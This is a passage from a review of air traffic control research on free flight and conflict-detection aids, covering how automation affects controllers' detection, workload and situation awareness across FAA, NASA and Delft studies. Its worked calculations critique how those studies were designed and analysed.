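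The workload results differ more. Free flight could reduce workload for the Dutch controllers, but it increased workload on most measures for the Jacksonville controllers in Endsley's study. Their remaining duties could also explain this difference, since the Jacksonville controllers had to deal with storms, turbulence and a dozen or more deviations in each run. In the fourth NLR experiment, airspace structure also affected controllers' workload.

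The Dutch team was also more optimistic that better equipment could help. In *Air Traffic Controller Strategies in Resolving Free Flight Traffic Conflicts*, Pekela and Hilburn (1998) gave controllers a display with conflict detection and resolution information normally shown in the cockpit. They report benefits for monitoring time and performance, and controllers liked the display.

DiMeo and colleagues describe the benefits more cautiously. In their account of a 1998 NLR study by the same two researchers, military controllers could use either a conventional radar display or a cockpit-style one with separate top and side views. Neither display was clearly better for detecting conflicts, but controllers detected resolutions slightly faster with the cockpit version. They all strongly agreed that it was useful, but tended to go back to the radar display in heavy traffic, so the cockpit version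 would not do much to reduce the delay found in dense traffic.

### When should a monitor step in?

When pilots are supposed to resolve conflicts themselves, the manager of exceptions that Dekker and Woods describe must both detect a potential conflict and decide how long to wait before stepping in. A controller who steps in early may overrule pilots who were about to act, which defeats the purpose of free flight, but waiting for better evidence that they won't act leaves less time to solve the problem.

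The decision can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the pilots will not resolve the conflict in time, *H* the harm that stepping in now would prevent if they don't, and *C* the cost of stepping in when they would have managed. Stepping in is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

As time passes without a manoeuvre, *p* rises. But *H* falls once there is too little time for a safe turn, because a late intervention prevents less harm. The best time for the controller to intervene is somewhere in between, and depends on how quickly pilots normally react. A controller who doesn't know whether the pilots have noticed the conflict has little basis for estimating *p*. Knowing the pilots' intent would therefore help the controller decide when to intervene, even if it didn't help with detection.

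The FAA and NASA studied the division of responsibility between pilots and controllers in the Air-Ground Integration Experiment, which they completed in February 2000. DiMeo and colleagues connected controllers in New Jersey with pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in California. Twelve controllers took part, along with six airline pilots who flew in crews of two. (Four supervisors replaced controllers in the last week, and the researchers left their data out of the main analysis.)

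Every participant worked under four arrangements. The first was current operations, and the second added a cockpit display that showed pilots nearby traffic and warned them of conflicts. The other two gave pilots increasing responsibility for separation. Each run had 16 planned conflicts across two simulated Memphis sectors, with aircraft on paths that would have led to a collision if nobody had acted. Controllers always had a detection aid called URET, which predicted conflicts about 20 minutes ahead.

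Controllers reported a higher workload and worried about safety when they shared responsibility for separation with pilots. They preferred to resolve conflicts earlier than the pilots did, and tended to cancel free flight when they thought pilots were delaying. The pilots liked shared separation, especially when they had the most responsibility, and rated it as somewhat safer than current operations. DiMeo's team found no sign that shared separation had compromised safety in the simulation.

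The cancellations are probably the most informative result for monitoring. They show that controllers who could still intervene did not wait for an emergency to do so. This may have kept the traffic safe, but it also means the experiment did not test what would happen if pilots resolved every conflict themselves. If controllers cancel free flight whenever pilots take longer than the controllers would like, an airline gains much less from the system than one would expect from the formal rules.

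It is difficult to judge whether the controllers cancelled too early. Only one aircraft had a full crew of participating pilots, while simulation pilots flew the others, largely from scripts, so a delay that alarmed a controller may sometimes have been scripted. The detection aid also warned controllers in every condition, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have found the conflicts without it. The twelve controllers worked in groups of four, so there were only three independent groups.

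Controllers rated their situation awareness as high under all four arrangements. This is only weak evidence that it was high, because self-ratings matched the objective tests poorly in Willems and Truitt's study.

Timing also affects how to interpret the seven operational errors in the simulation by Endsley and colleagues. When pilots could deviate at will, controllers were to reject or change a manoeuvre only if safety required it. Some controllers may have seen a conflict developing but waited too long for the pilots to correct it, which would be a failure of judgement or of the rule, not of detection. An experimenter could distinguish these failures by having controllers mark a pair of aircraft as soon as they notice a conflict, and recording separately when they intervene. A fixed deadline would also help, such as having controllers intervene if neither pilot has begun to manoeuvre four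 minutes before the loss of separation.

Pilots' own ability to detect conflicts determines how often a controller would face this choice. NASA and NLR studies cited by DiMeo and colleagues found that flight crews took longer to detect conflicts in dense traffic than in light traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors were also slowest in dense traffic. Pilots and controllers might therefore be late to detect the same conflicts, which weakens the argument that two independent checks make free flight safe even if the controller is slow.

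## Experiments with detection aids that can fail

If controllers are slow to find conflicts in free-flight traffic, a detection aid could look for them instead. But the aid can be wrong, so controllers have to monitor both the aid and the traffic. In experiments with professional controllers, a working aid improved performance. When the aid missed a conflict, however, controllers were worse at finding it than when they had no aid.

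### Misses and false alarms

A detection aid's accuracy depends on its information about where aircraft are going. Suppose the computer has a planned altitude of 33,000 feet for a climbing aircraft, but the pilot continues to 35,000, where another aircraft is about to cross. The aid projects the climb only to 33,000 feet and gives no alert, which is a miss. If the crossing traffic is instead at 33,000 feet and the pilot levels off early at 31,000, the aid gives a false alarm, warning of a conflict that will not happen. Free flight should make both errors more common, because pilots change their plans more often.

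Designers can reduce misses by increasing the predicted separation at which the aid alerts the controller, but this produces more false alarms. Even an accurate aid can give mostly false alarms, because very few pairs of aircraft are in conflict. Suppose an aid checks 1,000 pairs, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20 pairs. Only 9 of its roughly 29 alerts, or 31 percent, are correct. A manufacturer could report the aid's reliability as this figure, as the 90 percent of conflicts it detected, or as the 98 percent of all pairs it classified correctly.

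Misses and false alarms should also affect controllers differently. If an aid often misses conflicts, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that aircraft are safely separated, so a sensible controller keeps searching. If it often gives false alarms, the controller must spend time checking harmless pairs of aircraft, and may eventually respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them.

### A reliable aid and an inaccurate one

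Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a detection aid in two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers who monitored simulated free flight. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

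"Manual" performance in this study means performance without the aid, not active control. The experiments therefore provide no new evidence on whether issuing clearances helps controllers find conflicts. They show what happens when controllers who are already monitoring also hand part of the search to an aid. Metzger explains in her thesis that researchers proposed detection aids because controllers have difficulty intervening from a passive role. Free flight had already made controllers passive in separating aircraft, and the aids could make them more passive in looking for conflicts too.

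The lower workload and the missed conflict may have the same cause. Controllers who rely on the aid to search have less to do, but are also less likely to find conflicts the aid misses. Searching as thoroughly as before protects against those misses but saves little work. Designers who count the lower workload as a benefit should therefore ask which part of the work controllers have stopped doing.

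The evidence of harm comes from a single conflict. Experimenters have a good reason to use so few failures. A controller who has caught the aid in an error is likely to check it more carefully afterwards, so only the first failure shows how someone who still trusts the aid will behave. But the first failure gives only one yes-or-no result per controller, and that result may depend on the conflict. The harm could be much larger for a pair converging slowly in a crowded corner of the sector than for two aircraft heading straight at each other.

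Such results are convincing only if they show a fairly consistent pattern. When the same controllers face equivalent conflicts with and without an aid, only those who find one conflict and miss the other are informative. If five controllers find the conflict only without the aid and none finds it only with the aid, the result just fails the usual 5 percent test, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 6.25 percent of the time. With six controllers, the figure is 3.1 percent. If one controller had the opposite result, eight would be needed on the other side instead of six.

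It is hard to say whether an aid's failures would impair conflict detection more or less in daily work than in a simulator. Controllers in a simulator have little time to learn to trust an aid, and they know researchers may have planned something unusual. After months of daily work without a failure, they might check the aid less often. But long experience could also teach them which conflicts the aid tends to miss, such as those involving climbing aircraft, so they could search for those themselves.

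### Where controllers looked

Metzger also recorded eye movements, which show how controllers divided their visual attention. According to her thesis, these recordings could explain why controllers detected conflicts better with no aid than with an unreliable one. This makes a change in how controllers searched for conflicts a more likely cause than, for example, a general reluctance to report conflicts that the aid had not confirmed.

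Eye tracking can show whether a controller who missed a conflict never looked at one of the aircraft, or looked at both without recognizing that they were converging. If controllers don't look at the aircraft, showing the aid's alerts on the radar display may help, because they can then read an alert without looking away from the traffic. If they look at both aircraft but assume that the aid would have warned them of a conflict, moving the alerts won't help much. Training in which the aid occasionally fails would work better, since it would give controllers a reason to judge for themselves.

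Willems and Heiney (2002), in the FAA study *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, also found that software can draw attention away from the radar. With more automation, the controllers who assisted the radar controller looked more at the decision support tool and less at the radar display. More traffic had the opposite effect. Controllers may therefore return to the radar when they are busiest, which would partly protect them from the tool's misses but also make the tool less useful when they need it most.

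### Are misses worse than false alarms?

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared aids that tended to miss conflicts with aids that tended to give false alarms. They simulated mixed traffic, in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. When the aid was imperfect, their performance on the main task became significantly worse.

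Despite that decline, an imperfect aid may still be better than none. If controllers find 80 percent of conflicts unaided, 95 percent with a perfect aid, and 88 percent with an imperfect one, the imperfect aid still helps. Showing that an imperfect aid is worse than none requires a comparison with manual performance, as in Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, where controllers were worse at detecting one conflict with the aid than without it.

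Controllers tended to do worse when the aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, but the difference was only marginally significant. Such a difference would make sense, because a false alarm at least directs the controller's attention to a pair of aircraft, while the aid gives no warning of a conflict it misses. But a simulation may understate the harm from false alarms. Checking twenty harmless pairs in an afternoon is a nuisance, but a controller who did so every day for a year could learn to dismiss alerts without looking.

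Controllers also felt more confident about working without automation when their aid was imperfect. They had apparently noticed its weaknesses, but their performance still suffered. A controller can know that an aid sometimes fails without knowing when it has failed, which would be more useful.

Rovira and Parasuraman wondered whether an imperfect aid would also change how controllers treated the freely manoeuvring aircraft. They found no differences in trust ratings for these aircraft or in eye movements towards them. But controllers thought the free aircraft helped their performance more when they had automation than when they didn't. This opinion is about the combination of the two, and may only mean that an aid makes unpredictable traffic easier to tolerate.

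### Does an imperfect aid find more conflicts than it costs?

The benefit of an aid comes from conflicts that it flags and the controller would have missed. The cost comes from conflicts that the aid misses and the controller would have found without it. Let *r* be the share of conflicts that the aid flags, and *m* the share that a controller finds without an aid. When controllers have the aid, let *a* be the share of flagged conflicts they detect and *u* the share of unflagged ones. The benefit and cost, as shares of all conflicts, are

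benefit = *r* × (*a* − *m*)

cost = (1 − *r*) × (*m* − *u*)

They are equal when

*r* = (*m* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*)

Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 experiment provides measured values for *m*, averaged over active control and passive monitoring. The other inputs in this example are assumptions.

| Input | Moderate traffic | High traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found without an aid (*m*) | 85.3% | 34.8% | Measured in 2001 |
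| Flagged conflicts found with an aid (*a*) | 98% | 98% | Assumed |
| Unflagged conflicts found with an aid (*u*) | 51.2% | 20.9% | Assumed to be 40 percent lower than *m* |
| Conflicts the aid flags (*r*) | 90% | 90% | Assumed |

Now suppose that 100 conflicts occur at each traffic load.

| Result | Moderate traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra conflicts found among the 90 flagged | 11.4 | 56.9 |
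| Conflicts lost among the 10 unflagged | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reliability at which benefit and cost balance | 73% | 18% |

In moderate traffic, controllers find about 8 more conflicts in total with the aid, even though their own search becomes much worse. In high traffic, they find about 55 more. The balance point is so low in high traffic because unaided controllers miss most conflicts, so the aid can add many detections and can't reduce the controllers' own by much.

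An aid can still increase the number of conflicts found if the decline is larger than the assumed 40 percent. In the worst case, controllers stop searching and find none of the conflicts that the aid misses, which raises the balance point to 87 percent in moderate traffic and 36 percent in high traffic. As long as controllers respond to 98 percent of the alerts, an aid that flags more than 87 percent of conflicts increases the total number found at both traffic levels, however much they rely on it.

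However, a simple count treats all conflicts as equally dangerous. With the inputs in the table, the aid would do more harm than good in moderate traffic only if each lost conflict were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a typical conflict gained. That could happen if the aid mainly misses late, unexpected manoeuvres, which leave little time to act, and mainly flags slow convergences that somebody would have noticed eventually.

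The conflicts that an aid misses may also be harder or easier than average for people to detect. If the aid misses a conflict because a pilot climbs unannounced, the climb will probably surprise an unaided controller too, so the controller loses less by relying on the aid. But if the aid misses a conflict because its database has an outdated altitude, and the radar plainly shows the correct one, the controller could easily have found the conflict and so loses more. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and how early controllers find each conflict.

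Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment concerns only one part of this calculation, the difference between *m* and *u* for a particular conflict. An aid can be very useful overall even when this difference is large. The opposite mistake is to accept an aid because it raises the average and ignore the conflicts it misses. Passengers benefit from a higher average, but a designer can often reduce the remaining risk by adding a second, independent aid or having the controller keep searching.

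### A second task for the supervisor

If an aid reduces the work of monitoring, managers may give controllers something else to do. Jara and Corker (2002), in *Supervisory control*, tested the effect of a second task on 17 air traffic control specialists, who always had a conflict probe (another name for a detection aid). In one condition they only monitored the traffic, and in the other they also had the second task. Either 80 or 100 percent of the aircraft were in free flight.

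Workload was significantly higher with the second task, and there were more separation violations. The aid evidently didn't relieve controllers enough for them to take on other work without performing worse. This is evidence against a strong version of the spare-capacity theory, in which monitors have attention left over that they can use freely. It is less informative about trust in automation, because Jara and Corker varied the workload, not the reliability of the probe. Controllers could have noticed even a correct alert late because they were busy.

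Jara and Corker call monitoring with the probe "shared control" and the condition with the second task "traded control". They define traded control as an arrangement in which either the person or the automation handles a task, and the task can shift between them. But the specialists still had to monitor the traffic during the second task. The results therefore show only that controllers do worse when they have to divide their attention, not that they do worse when they hand over a task completely.

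The specialists did better on the second task when all aircraft were in free flight than when only 80 percent were. Mixed traffic may be more demanding because controllers have to remember which aircraft are in free flight. The better score could also mean that controllers paid less attention to the traffic, perhaps because they felt less responsible for it. Comparing separation violations at the two percentages would help distinguish these explanations.

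The study had no condition without a probe, so it can't show whether the probe made the second task easier to manage. An experimenter could add that condition and also have the probe miss one conflict while controllers are busy. If the second task hurts detection mainly when the probe gives no alert, it is reducing the controllers' own search for conflicts. If it hurts detection just as much when the probe does give an alert, controllers are too busy to respond.

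### Three levels of decision support

Willems and Heiney studied 16 fully qualified controllers from en route centres who directed traffic in a simulation, so they stayed in active control at every level of automation. With no automation, they used paper flight strips. With limited automation, they had electronic strips that indicated conflicts. With full automation, they had a conflict probe and trial planning, which lets controllers test a change of route or altitude on the computer before issuing a clearance. Traffic was either low or high.

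Two controllers often share a busy en route sector. The radar controller is mainly responsible for the traffic on the radar display, and the data controller helps and plans further ahead. Controllers in the study took both positions. Willems and Heiney measured situation awareness in several ways, including Endsley's SAGAT questions, the controllers' own ratings, an expert observer's ratings and SAVANT, a new tool for questioning controllers about the traffic using data from the operational system.

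The report is inconsistent about its main result. According to the abstract, awareness fell as automation increased. The executive summary first says that awareness was lower with limited automation than with either none or full automation. It then says that the objective measures and the controllers' ratings of how aware they were of potential violations showed lower awareness with full automation and high traffic. The use of different measures may explain some of the inconsistency, because automation could reduce one kind of awareness and not another. But Willems and Heiney's study is weak evidence that awareness declines steadily with each step of automation.

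Limited automation may also have been the worst because controllers lost their familiar paper strips but did not yet have the planning functions of the full tool. If so, the problem lies in that particular combination of equipment, and designers should be careful about assuming that an intermediate level of automation is a safe compromise.

Expert observers rated performance higher with more automation whenever they noticed a difference. This is consistent with the reduced awareness, because a controller can perform well while knowing less about the traffic as long as the tool works and supplies the missing information. Lower awareness becomes a serious problem only when the tool is wrong. To test that, the researchers would have had to measure whether controllers found conflicts that the tool had missed.

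Workload increased with more automation in the FAA study, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's reliable aid reduced it. Their aid only helped detect conflicts. The FAA tool also provided flight lists, graphic plans and trial planning, which controllers had to read and operate, and they had never seen the tool before the study. Giving controllers new functions can add work, at least at first, even if an aid for a task they already do can reduce it.

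Automation also affected how the two controllers worked together. With full automation, controllers spent considerably longer on calls to the next sector in low traffic than in high traffic. Willems and Heiney suggested that, with few aircraft, the controllers had time to work out detailed plans and discuss them. In high traffic, the radar controller needed help, which drew the data controller away from planning. The researchers concluded that automation might seem beneficial in low traffic but upset the balance between the two positions in high traffic.

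When the data controller spends more time with the detection aid, the radar controller gets less help spotting conflicts. But two controllers could also catch conflicts that the aid misses if one used it while the other searched the radar independently. An experiment with a single controller could not show either effect, so simulations would have to test both with complete teams.

Controllers trusted the tool more at higher levels of automation and less in high traffic. The higher trust could be justified if the full tool was more useful. It would be a problem only if trust rose faster than the tool's accuracy, and comparing trust ratings across levels of automation can't show whether it did.

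### Which function should the computer take over?

Software can do more than detect conflicts. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, compared four functions in a simplified, game-like simulation of traffic approaching two airports. The eight participants, whom the paper does not describe as controllers, directed aircraft to runways while also watching a gauge and correcting it when its pointer left the acceptable range.

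The automation was adaptive, switching on and off during a run. Doing badly on the gauge counted as a sign that a participant's workload was too high, and the computer then took over one function. When the participant did well again, the simulation went back to manual control. Each person completed two runs in every mode, including a mode that was manual throughout.

| Function automated | What the software did | Safe landings in manual periods |
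|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination | More |
| Information analysis | Listed data on all aircraft and identified pairs in conflict | More |
| Decision making | Identified conflicts and recommended clearances | Fewer |
| Action implementation | Took over aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre | Fewer |

The information analysis mode is closest to a detection aid. Participants could apparently return to manual work more easily after software had only found conflicts for them than after it had also recommended solutions. Perry and colleagues suggest that people need time to go back to identifying conflicts themselves after working from the computer's recommendations.

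Unequal time in each mode is a more mundane explanation. The automated periods were longer with decision-making automation, and Perry and colleagues say this may be why so many aircraft landed during them. But every run lasted 30 minutes, so longer automated periods also left less time to land aircraft under manual control. Participants who always land one aircraft every three minutes will land five in 15 minutes of manual control and only three in 9 minutes, although they are no worse at the task. Landings per minute of manual control would be a fairer measure.

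During the automated periods, participants had more conflicts with decision-making automation than with information analysis. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited for the computer to warn them before thinking about a solution. Such overreliance is plausible, but the same objection applies here, because longer automated periods also allow more time for conflicts.

The landing result is fairly robust statistically. The published test, with an F value of 7.58, treats repeated runs as separate cases and so uses 68 error degrees of freedom, although eight people in five modes provide only 28. Correcting for this lowers F to about 3.1 in the worst case, still above the 2.71 needed for significance. The evidence for an effect on awareness is much weaker. Participants perceived basic facts about the aircraft better with information acquisition automation, but the test treated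 every freeze of the simulation as a separate case. The same correction would reduce its F value from 3.78 to below 1.

The mode of automation had no significant effect on the number of conflicts or collisions during manual periods. The landing result, even if sound, therefore concerns how efficiently people handled traffic after automation and is not good evidence that they became worse at keeping aircraft apart. The return to manual control was also unusually easy, because the computer handed over only when a participant was doing well on the gauge, whereas a real failure could come at the busiest moment.

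Earlier studies differ on which functions are best to automate. Perry and colleagues cite Clamann, Wright and Kaber (2002), who found that people adapted better when software helped them collect information or carry out actions than when it helped with planning and decisions. But Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that automating decisions was better for situation awareness than automating monitoring and implementation. These results are compatible if a computer's advice leaves people time to watch the traffic but makes them less practised at deciding what to do. The results do not show that one function is always safest to automate.

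### When the whole system stops

An aid that misses one conflict is harder to supervise than one that visibly shuts down, because nothing alerts the controller to start searching. But a shutdown removes all of the software's help at once. These failures became more relevant as American planners moved from free flight towards more ground-based automation. In 2007 the Joint Planning and Development Office, which worked on modernizing U.S. airspace, proposed automated systems to help controllers handle more traffic, according to *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a Texas Tech University thesis.

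Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. General Aviation News (2009) reported that those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions when it failed. Sethumadhavan attributed this to overreliance and to controllers being left out of decisions. She recommended looking for a level and type of automation that keep the controller involved, rather than avoiding automation.

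The large sample is an advantage here. Suppose the true detection rates for an unflagged conflict are 85 percent without automation and 51 percent with it, as in the moderate-traffic example. If each person faces only one such conflict, an experimenter needs about 25 people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Few researchers can recruit 50 professional controllers, so they must often choose between a few professionals and many people they have to train themselves.

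Newly trained participants are suitable for testing whether automation can impair detection, but less suitable for estimating how large the loss would be among professionals. A controller with ten years of manual experience has skills to return to when the software stops, like the students in Kessel and Wickens's experiment who monitored better after first controlling the cursor. A novice has had only a few hours to learn the manual task. This difference may shrink once some controllers have worked with automation from the start of their careers.

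Newer aids both detect conflicts and recommend how to resolve them. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* examines this kind of software in a simulation study with 24 participants. It points out that most evidence on imperfect aids comes from systems that only give alerts, and may not apply to aids that do both. A resolution aid can also fail by identifying a real conflict but recommending a manoeuvre that causes another one. In that case, the controller is at least looking at the right aircraft, but has to evaluate the proposed solution as well as confirm the conflict.

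*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studies another possibility, which is to divide the aircraft between the controller and the computer. Controllers would keep practising every part of the job on their own flights, from finding conflicts to issuing clearances. Conflicts between one of the controller's flights and one of the computer's would be the difficult cases, because the controller and the computer could each wait for the other to act.

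## Simulations in which software separates the traffic

When software both finds and resolves conflicts, the controller has little separating to do until the software reaches a limit or makes a mistake. NASA's Ames Research Center simulated this arrangement around 2010. Controllers handled far more aircraft than they could have separated manually, but no one worked the same traffic without the software, so the simulations are weak evidence about the effect of monitoring itself. In later experiments, which changed less of the controller's job at once, NASA automated only the search for conflicts, and Delft University of Technology handed only some of the aircraft to software.

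### Three-hour runs with up to 62 aircraft in a sector

Most simulator runs are too short for controllers to get bored or tired. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes four three-hour runs in which 12 controllers took turns at eight high-altitude sectors under three supervisors. Controllers worked one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks, and briefed each other when they changed places.

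The software looked for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead. When it found one, it calculated a new route or altitude and sent it to the aircraft by data link without asking the controller. It referred a conflict to the controller only if the solution exceeded set limits on delay or on the change of path or altitude. *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*, by Wing, Prevot and colleagues, gives the example of a conflict that requires a 4,000-foot altitude change when the software may order no more than 2,200 feet. The controller can then approve the large change, look for a different one or move the other aircraft.

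A second program, TSAFE, handled conflicts with less than three minutes left. It calculated an emergency turn, which the system sent two minutes before the predicted loss of separation. The turn left the aircraft without a route to its destination, so the controller had to provide a new one. Controllers also steered traffic around storms and adjusted arrival times at busy airports.

The sectors had an official limit of 18 aircraft. In the simulation they held between 19 and 29 on average, depending on the hour and the run, and one sector reached 62. At that peak there were 1,891 pairs of aircraft, compared with 153 at the official limit, so no controller could have checked the software's work pair by pair. The display wasn't designed for that either, since it showed most aircraft as a symbol with an altitude. A full label appeared only when an aircraft was in a short-term conflict or the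 controller asked for one.

Controllers' workload depended on the tasks left to them and hardly on the number of aircraft. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated mental workload at 3.67 without storms and 4.75 with them, and at 3.41 with light arrival traffic and 4.62 with heavy. After quiet periods, some described the work as "dull and boring" and said they had never had to step in. Prevot and colleagues asked which tasks controllers would like to do themselves. Of the 17 answers that named any tasks, 13 included approving climbs and descents, and 8 included resolving short-term conflicts. The team reports no test of situation awareness, so it is unknown how well controllers could have described the traffic they were supervising.

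### Where aircraft lost separation

Without intervention, the scripted traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. Only 42 losses occurred, some of them caused by manoeuvres during the run rather than by the script, and in eight of the 42 the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart. Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of every loss and assigned causes, sometimes more than one per loss. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

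| Cause | Share of the 42 losses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% | 27 |
| New conflict after an emergency turn | 24% | 10 |
| Poor solution from the route-planning software | 19% | 8 |
| Controller and software issued clashing solutions | 12% | 5 |
| Controller's error of judgement | 12% | 5 |
| Mistake by a simulation pilot | 5% | 2 |

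Prevot and colleagues concluded that the automation rather than the people caused most losses of separation. This is a reasonable guide to what to fix first. In 33 of the 42 losses, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which is when software predicts paths least accurately. A wider safety margin would probably have prevented many of the milder cases.

But the controller also did not resolve in time any of the 27 conflicts that the software found late or missed. Whether that reflects badly on the controllers depends on how many of the software's misses they caught, which the team does not report. Controllers who caught 3 of 30 misses would be a poor backup and those who caught 243 of 270 a very good one, though 27 losses would remain in both cases. The concept also did not ask controllers to search for conflicts, so a low catch rate would reflect their instructions and display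 as much as their attention.

There is weak evidence that time on the job mattered. Twenty losses of separation occurred in the third hour, 12 in the second and 10 in the first. The first hour had less traffic, but the second and third both averaged about 26 aircraft per sector. Even so, a split of those two hours' 32 losses at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in five. In addition, 31 percent of the losses fell within the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift, which make up about 22 percent of an hour. An excess this large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Shift changes may well be a weak point, since the incoming controller is new to the traffic, but there is too little evidence here to establish that.

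### Why a whole concept is a poor test of monitoring

Prevot and colleagues kept the division of work between controller and software the same in every run of their simulation and varied only the traffic and the weather. They intended the study as a first exploration of the concept, not as a test of the controller's role.

Adding a manual condition would have been difficult. Such software is meant to let one controller handle more aircraft than is possible by hand, so controllers working manually could not manage the traffic levels that matter most. A comparison is possible at lower levels, but the results would be hard to interpret because the concept also replaced the radio with data link, automated the handoffs and removed most of the text from the display. If controllers in the automated system overlooked a conflict, any of these changes might be responsible.

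Wing and colleagues compared two new concepts using the same traffic. In one, controllers at Ames supervised separation software on the ground. In the other, pilots at NASA's Langley Research Center separated their own aircraft with help from onboard software. Where the researchers could compare the two, they found no substantial differences in performance or acceptability. In both, some conflicts were detected too late to resolve in time. The two groups differed in profession, equipment and location as well as in their part in resolving conflicts, so any one of these differences could have had a real effect even though the results were similar.

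A cleaner comparison keeps the system and changes a single function. Homola, Mercer and colleagues (2009) did this in *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations*, where controllers handled short-term conflicts with or without the emergency software TSAFE at two and three times current traffic. This design can measure what TSAFE contributes, but not what controllers lose by no longer watching for conflicts, because the rest of the system stays highly automated in both conditions.

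### Resolving a conflict that someone else found

In 2015, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues ran the NASA experiment that comes closest to isolating the search for conflicts, reported in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*. Eight retired controllers resolved conflicts in two conditions. In one, they watched the traffic, pressed a key when they believed two aircraft were in conflict, and then resolved the conflict. In the other, software searched for conflicts, and the screen stayed blank until the software found one. The traffic then appeared with the two aircraft highlighted, and the screen went blank again once the controller had resolved the conflict.

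The table gives the share of conflicts for which controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds of detection.

| Conflicts | Software searched | Controller searched |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 59% |
| Current traffic, up to 18 aircraft | 46% | 56% |
| Denser traffic, up to 22 aircraft | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

Controllers who had searched for conflicts themselves were quicker in all five comparisons, though the comparisons overlap and are not independent. Mercer and colleagues took this as evidence that finding a conflict helps a controller resolve it. The difference was largest in the denser traffic, where the passive monitors in Metzger and Parasuraman's study also fell furthest behind.

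Much of the difference may come from when the experimenters started timing. Suppose a controller needs 20 seconds to understand how two aircraft are converging and another 25 to choose and issue a clearance. A controller who is searching does the first part before pressing the key, so the measured time is 25 seconds. A controller who has been looking at a blank screen does both parts after the alert, so the measured time for the same work is 45 seconds. Anyone who pressed the key late also looked faster than they were. Controllers complained that overlapping labels cluttered the screen when the traffic reappeared.

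The software's search did better on a measure that matters more for safety. Controllers issued many solutions with less than 200 seconds left before the loss of separation when they searched for conflicts themselves, but very few when the software did the searching. Screen recordings showed that controllers searching for themselves sometimes waited on purpose, so that one clearance would fit into a larger plan for the sector. Their late solutions therefore don't necessarily mean that they noticed the conflicts late. With the software searching, they tended to fix each conflict as it appeared.

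A blank screen is a harsher condition than any real monitoring job, and Mercer and colleagues did not propose using it in practice. But it shows that people who take over a problem need time to understand it, even when the alert identifies the right aircraft. They have enough time if the software warns them several minutes ahead, but may not in the two or three minutes before a loss of separation, when NASA's earlier software had its worst failures.

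### Giving the software some of the aircraft

NASA divided the work by task, whereas the Delft researchers divide it by aircraft. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing such a system and supplied the controllers for the experiments.

The plan is to automate simple flights first, but an aircraft that is simple by itself can still be in the way of others. In the first experiment, reported in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six controllers decided for themselves which flights to automate. Each worked a 95-minute run with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time and saw suggestions based on a simple rule, such as automating every flight that had to climb or descend no more than 2,000 feet, or every flight in one of two sectors. Most ignored the suggestions. They looked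 mainly at the traffic around each aircraft, and often took control of a flight for less than a minute to climb or turn it before handing it back to the automation.

The controllers kept aircraft under human control for only 23 percent of their flight time and delegated them to the software for the rest. They still issued 51 percent of the clearances, partly because the software couldn't turn aircraft. Their workload ratings did not vary with the number of aircraft they had delegated.

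Controllers' duty to watch for conflicts between the two groups may also explain why delegating aircraft helped them so little. The software resolved conflicts between its own aircraft, but the controller had to resolve any "mixed conflict" between a human-controlled aircraft and an automated one. If the software controls 15 of 30 aircraft, then 105 of the 435 possible pairs involve only automated aircraft, 105 involve only human-controlled ones, and 225 are mixed. The controller is still responsible for 330 pairs, or 76 percent. The aircraft in most of these pairs will never come close to each other, but the controller still has to rule out a conflict.

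### Conflicts between the two groups

All six controllers said that they paid less attention to the automated aircraft, although they knew that they remained responsible for them. One controller did not notice a short-term mixed conflict until the alert surprised him. He explained that the automated aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). Controllers avoided all the other mixed conflicts in good time. This is only one case, but it shows how dividing the traffic could create a blind spot, because colour that helps controllers concentrate on their own aircraft also makes it easier to disregard the others.

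*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to handle mixed conflicts, in which the software controls one aircraft and the controller the other. The controller can resolve the conflict or hand the second aircraft to the software. The software can propose a solution for the controller to accept or reject. It can also steer its own aircraft around the controller's, which saves the controller work but rules out solutions that move the other aircraft. Leaving mixed conflicts to the controller prevents both sides from acting at once and cancelling out each other's solutions, but the controller must then keep track of the software's aircraft, which people are more likely to forget once they have delegated them.

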